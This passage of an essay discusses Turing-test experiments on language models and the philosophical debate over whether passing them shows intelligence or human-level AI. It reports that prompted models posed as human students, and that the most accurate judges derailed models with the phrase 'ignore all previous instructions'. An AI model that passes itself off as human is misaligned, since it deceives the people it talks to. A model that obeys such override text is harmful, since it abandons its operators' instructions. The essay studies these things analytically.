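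Time is unlikely to be the main reason. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right in this experiment, and LLaMa-3.1 later did well in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations. The prompt is a more likely cause. It told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student but to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, and few students chat like that. The experiment shows that a capable model can lose when its character is unconvincing, which agrees with Jones and Bergen's results for models without a persona.

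In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report an experiment in Finland in which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt. They gave it the description of the experiment that the human players received and asked for a prompt that would help a language model pass. They expected the model to lose because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 three-player games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

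This partly answers Bergen's doubt, since the model came up with its own way to seem human. However, the researchers told it to match the length of the human's answer each time, which removed one of the clues that had exposed GPT-4. The sample is also small. If the undecided judges are excluded, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35 to 67 per cent. Although the games were long, the typical judge asked only five questions.

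Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. Judges who relied on slang, grammar or typos were wrong more often than right. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models tended to work better. One judge chose the partner who had left out a comma and written the Finnish equivalent of "gonna".

### Expert judges and the 2029 bet

Later experiments have used three players and longer conversations, two of the conditions that Mitchell found missing in 2024. She also found practised judges missing, and no controlled experiment appears to have tested a current language model with an expert panel since. The Loebner Prize used expert panels but ended before models of this kind existed. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists and philosophers as judges, in line with Turing's 1952 remark about juries. Dolan lists a comparison between experts and the general public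 as future research.

Experts might do better. In the three-player study, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges thought of these methods. Jones and Bergen point out that the tricks may not explain the accuracy, since shrewd judges may be more likely to try them. Teaching the methods to a random half of the judges would settle the question fairly cheaply.

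The most demanding Turing test with agreed rules comes from a 2002 bet, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered $10,000 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three human foils by text, spending two hours with each. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

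Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest conversations, and the ranking compares the machine with real people. But with only three judges, a machine that has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each one would still fool two or more in about 22 per cent of attempts, so the test's difficulty depends largely on the ranking. As of December 2026, the bet remains open.

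## Defences of behavioural tests and the case for human-level AI

Most philosophers who defend Turing's test have in mind a harder test than any that experimenters have run. A behavioural test judges intelligence by what a system does, not by how it works inside, so its value depends on what the judge asks. Mitchell makes two arguments, and most of the defences answer only one of them. The first, about procedure, is that judges with a few minutes to chat ask too little. The second, about principle, is that fluent conversation would not prove general intelligence even if the judges asked a great deal.

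### The oral examination

Turing brought up the viva voce in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing proposed to question the machine about its sonnet. A student who has memorised a good answer usually can't defend it under follow-up questions. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as those in the dialogue Turing had imagined.

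This is a reply to the argument from principle, because on this view a judge has more to go on than fluency. Mitchell's own position is close to it. In her Quanta Magazine interview, she described a student who has memorised a textbook problem and can't solve a slightly different version. She also said that chatbots can write a coherent short story but often fail in odd ways when someone asks them about it. Turing's examiner would catch such a machine by asking the same kinds of questions.

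But an examiner can catch a student who is reciting memorised answers only because students can't memorise an answer to every follow-up question. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that tests designed for people assume the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. To examine a language model properly, the judge has to ask questions that nobody has already answered in writing, but the judges in the experiments mostly made small talk.

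The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the defence further in his 1985 chapter "Can Machines Think?". He called Turing's test a "quick probe", a short test that is hard to pass without many abilities it doesn't directly check. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", "they" means the group. If the reason is "they feared violence", it means the committee. Readers can't work this out from grammar alone and need to know something about committees and demonstrators. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, but a judge can always invent another question on another subject. Dennett concluded that nothing could survive a demanding interrogation without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. Descartes had held that no machine could arrange words to answer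 whatever anyone said in its presence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that he would have thought Turing's test a good one.

Dennett also explained how a quick probe can fail. Suppose we call a city great if, on any given day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. This test works well until a city sets out to pass it. Great Falls, Montana, could pass by hiring some musicians, basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett thought that open questioning was too demanding for such a stunt to succeed.

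The persona prompt that helped GPT-4.5 looks rather like a rented Rembrandt. Dennett could answer that the judges weren't really probing. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes up Dennett's later distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and links friendly conversation with credulous judges. Most of the judges in the experiments had friendly conversations. Dennett's defence therefore doesn't answer Mitchell's complaint about procedure. It challenges her argument from principle, but only for a kind of test that no controlled experiment appears to have given a current model.

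### The lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block, another philosopher, described a machine that would fool even an aggressive judge. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour, and store them all in a giant table. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, giving the right answers isn't enough for intelligence. Mitchell's argument from principle requires that fluency be possible without thought, and Block's machine is a pure example, with perfect fluency and no thought.

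The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ likely messages of *n* characters. Jones and Bergen allowed up to 300 characters per message in the three-player study, so the table would need about 2³⁰⁰ entries, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, to cover the likely versions of a single message of that length. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that can handle whatever the judge types must therefore produce its answers from something far more compact than a table.

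Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, builds this reply into an account of what a pass can prove. He tries to reconcile the standard philosophical view, that a pass is not sufficient for intelligence, with the strong feeling that it would be perverse to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which a questioner becomes convinced of something by asking random questions that a cheat would probably get wrong. If a machine can answer only half of all possible questions sensibly, its chance of answering 20 random ones in a row is about one in a million. A pass can therefore be very strong statistical evidence of a general ability to answer, and Block's table can't explain it because the universe is too small to hold such a table.

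On this account, passing the test is evidence of intelligence, not a definition of it. The philosopher James Moor had also read the game as an inductive test. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes Moor and a 1952 broadcast in which Turing declined to define thinking but said that, if pressed, he would call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

Shieber's statistical argument for the test depends on how wide a range of topics the judge covers. Twenty questions about a stranger's weekend are a poor sample of everything a person can discuss. Shieber could therefore dismiss Eugene Goostman in 2014 without giving up his defence of the test, and he would also have grounds to discount much of the small talk in the later experiments.

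The philosopher Tim Maudlin considers the size of the table irrelevant. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argued that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right output, it is an open question how large such a system must be. He added that language models show it can be smaller than the universe. His argument counts against defining intelligence by behaviour, which Shieber doesn't do. Maudlin also assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute.

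Maudlin's other argument is better. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if you know that people have been making fake fruit. Similarly, developers train language models to produce text like ours, so humanlike text from a model is weaker evidence of a mind than the same text from a stranger. This is a good reason to discount the evidence, though it doesn't establish by how much.

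### The hidden human as a control

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who co-authored the New Zealand study with no time limit, has argued that Turing's game controls for anthropomorphism. A judge who sees minds everywhere will see one in the human contestant too, so the tendency gives the machine no advantage. The judge also has to identify the human, and loses by crediting the machine too readily. ELIZA's original users had no human to compare it with and faced no penalty for being mistaken.

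Having judges compare the machine with a human is the most direct answer to Mitchell's argument about procedure, and the experiments partly support it. Judges in the three-player study rejected ELIZA about three-quarters of the time. But the comparison cancels a bias only if it helps both players equally, and GPT-4.5's persona helped only the machine.

Proudfoot also gives a more radical reply to the argument from principle. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes him to be treating intelligence somewhat as many philosophers treat colour. On this reading, being intelligent is partly a matter of seeming so to a normal judge under the conditions of the game, just as, for those philosophers, being red is a matter of looking red to normal observers in good light.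 If so, Mitchell can't dismiss the judge's reaction as a source of error, because it is part of what makes something intelligent.

This view has the awkward consequence that a machine could become less intelligent overnight because the judges had learned what to look for. People's expectations of chatbots change much more from year to year than normal eyesight does.

### Humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen have moved away from treating the test as a measure of intelligence. In 2023, they already thought that intelligence "narrowly conceived" was not enough to pass. In the preprint of their three-player study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they wrote that the results had implications for the debate about what kind of intelligence language models have. In the abstract of the published version, they write instead that the results raise questions about how well the test measures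 intelligence.

They now suggest that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly, how closely a player matches the judge's idea of a human and differs from the judge's idea of an AI. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main thing that would give a machine away. In the three-player study, one of the most reliable reasons for calling a partner human was that the partner didn't know something. Judges' expectations will probably keep changing, so a machine that passes one year might not pass in another.

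Jones and Bergen say their results partly confirm the objection that judges are gullible, because ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona. But they deny that a machine can win by tricks alone, since in a three-player test it must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That claim is too strong, because real people don't usually try to sound especially human, so a machine that exaggerates the signs of being human could beat most of them. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether the human participants would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

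If they are right about humanlikeness, Mitchell's conclusion follows for a different reason. Passing a Turing test doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent, partly because most judges aren't looking for intelligence.

### A cascade of evidence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, four other researchers at UC San Diego answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). One of them is the linguist Leon Bergen, not to be confused with Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests.

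They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They don't require perfection, since no individual human can do everything. They also point out that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and want machines judged the same way. In their view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.

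Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three tiers into which they sort this evidence:

| Tier | What it requires | Do current models reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few humans manage it |

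GPT-4.5's Turing test result of 73 per cent belongs on the lowest tier of evidence. Mitchell's argument about procedure therefore weakens the essay only slightly, because its case for human-level AI rests mostly on other evidence.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus nevertheless treat the Turing test as a typical example of the evidence. They object that developers can game such tests, and cite Eugene Goostman's success with gullible judges. That criticism is fair in Eugene's case, but it doesn't explain why judges who rejected ELIZA accepted GPT-4.5.

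They are more persuasive about the difference between behaviour and mechanism. In 1964, psychologists reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs of people could do so with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that the birds reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi's group compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often agreed with people, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models remained confident.

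This difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on a model's advice. But the researchers found it by comparing how people and models behaved on the same task. Their study therefore counts against their own claim that we can learn nothing about the underlying process from behavioural similarity, since a longer list of similarities would have made such a difference less likely. The dispute is also partly about which behaviour to test, since Marcus has proposed a behavioural test of his own, in which a machine would watch a new television programme and answer questions about it.

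In a letter in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects behavioural evidence more completely. He argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as similar black boxes. He says we don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know that language models work by predicting tokens, and this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. In his view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

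If a machine counts as intelligent only when its mechanism doesn't account for what it does, no computer could qualify. By the same standard, a complete neuroscience would show that people aren't intelligent either. "Predicting tokens" also describes the task on which developers train a model, not what the model computes to perform it. Turing expected something like this in 1950, when he allowed for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operated.

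The philosopher Daniel Story raised a different problem with the definition in a comment at Daily Nous. He argued that if human-level AI means doing almost everything a human mind can do, Chen and colleagues can't dismiss tasks that involve controlling a body as an "anthropocentric bias", because their definition already takes humans as the standard. They answer the general objection about bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had decades of experience of the physical world, so his case shows only that an intelligent person can lose most movement and stay intelligent.

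### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review is a stronger challenge to the tiers. She uses the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how AI systems do very well on some problems and fail unexpectedly on similar ones. In people, one skill often predicts another. Someone who wins a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, for example, can certainly do school arithmetic. If AI systems are jagged, success on the expert tier doesn't guarantee competence on the tier below.

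One of Mitchell's examples is a sum about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which leaves the answer at 190, and found that models did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Those models are now old, and one such example can't show how uneven the abilities of current models are. Mitchell's broader complaint is that benchmarks rarely predict performance in real work, since a job is more than a series of separate tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would outperform radiologists within five years and said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there is a shortage of them.

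Chen and colleagues can reply that human abilities are uneven too, and that a professor who can't cook still counts as generally intelligent. The disagreement is therefore about how uneven a mind can be before the word "general" is no longer useful, and neither side gives a figure.

### Results that need no judge

The credulity argument applies when a person has to judge whether a machine's words show understanding, but not when a computer can check the result. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean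 and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean is not subject to the ELIZA effect, because it rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do this without forming any opinion of Claude. The proof also makes part of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues out of date. They had played down earlier AI proofs partly because some of the problems were obscure, but mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

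Such a proof shows what the machine produced, but not how general its ability is. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the credit is shared. Mitchell's comparison with Deep Blue also applies, because success in pure mathematics may not carry over to other fields. In her July interview with Quanta Magazine, she recalled an old discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It combined mathematical ideas and produced mostly junk, so a person had to pick out the few interesting results. A proof checker can now do part of that sorting by rejecting every argument that fails, a great advantage that most work outside mathematics lacks.

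Epoch AI, a research group, looked at work of that other kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a machine would be a poor replacement for the human judge here.

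OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. These results support Mitchell's complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, but they don't refute Chen and colleagues, because most people would also fall short of what a specialist research group expects of its staff.

### Without the human yardstick

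José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues proposed in *Science* in August 2026 that researchers stop using human likeness as the standard for judging AI. Their article, "The next Turing tests", offers three other standpoints, which CHIA summarises. Diversity means asking whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, without ranking systems on a single scale that runs up to human level and beyond. Partnership means asking whether people who work with the system think better or lose their skills. Systemicity means asking whether its use benefits society, including people who never use it themselves.

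The proposal suits jagged systems because a hospital choosing software to read scans doesn't need to know whether it is generally intelligent. A judge's readiness to trust a fluent machine distorts the results of a Turing test, but such credulity should be among the things a study of partnership measures, because a person who trusts a chatbot too much will rely on it when it is wrong.
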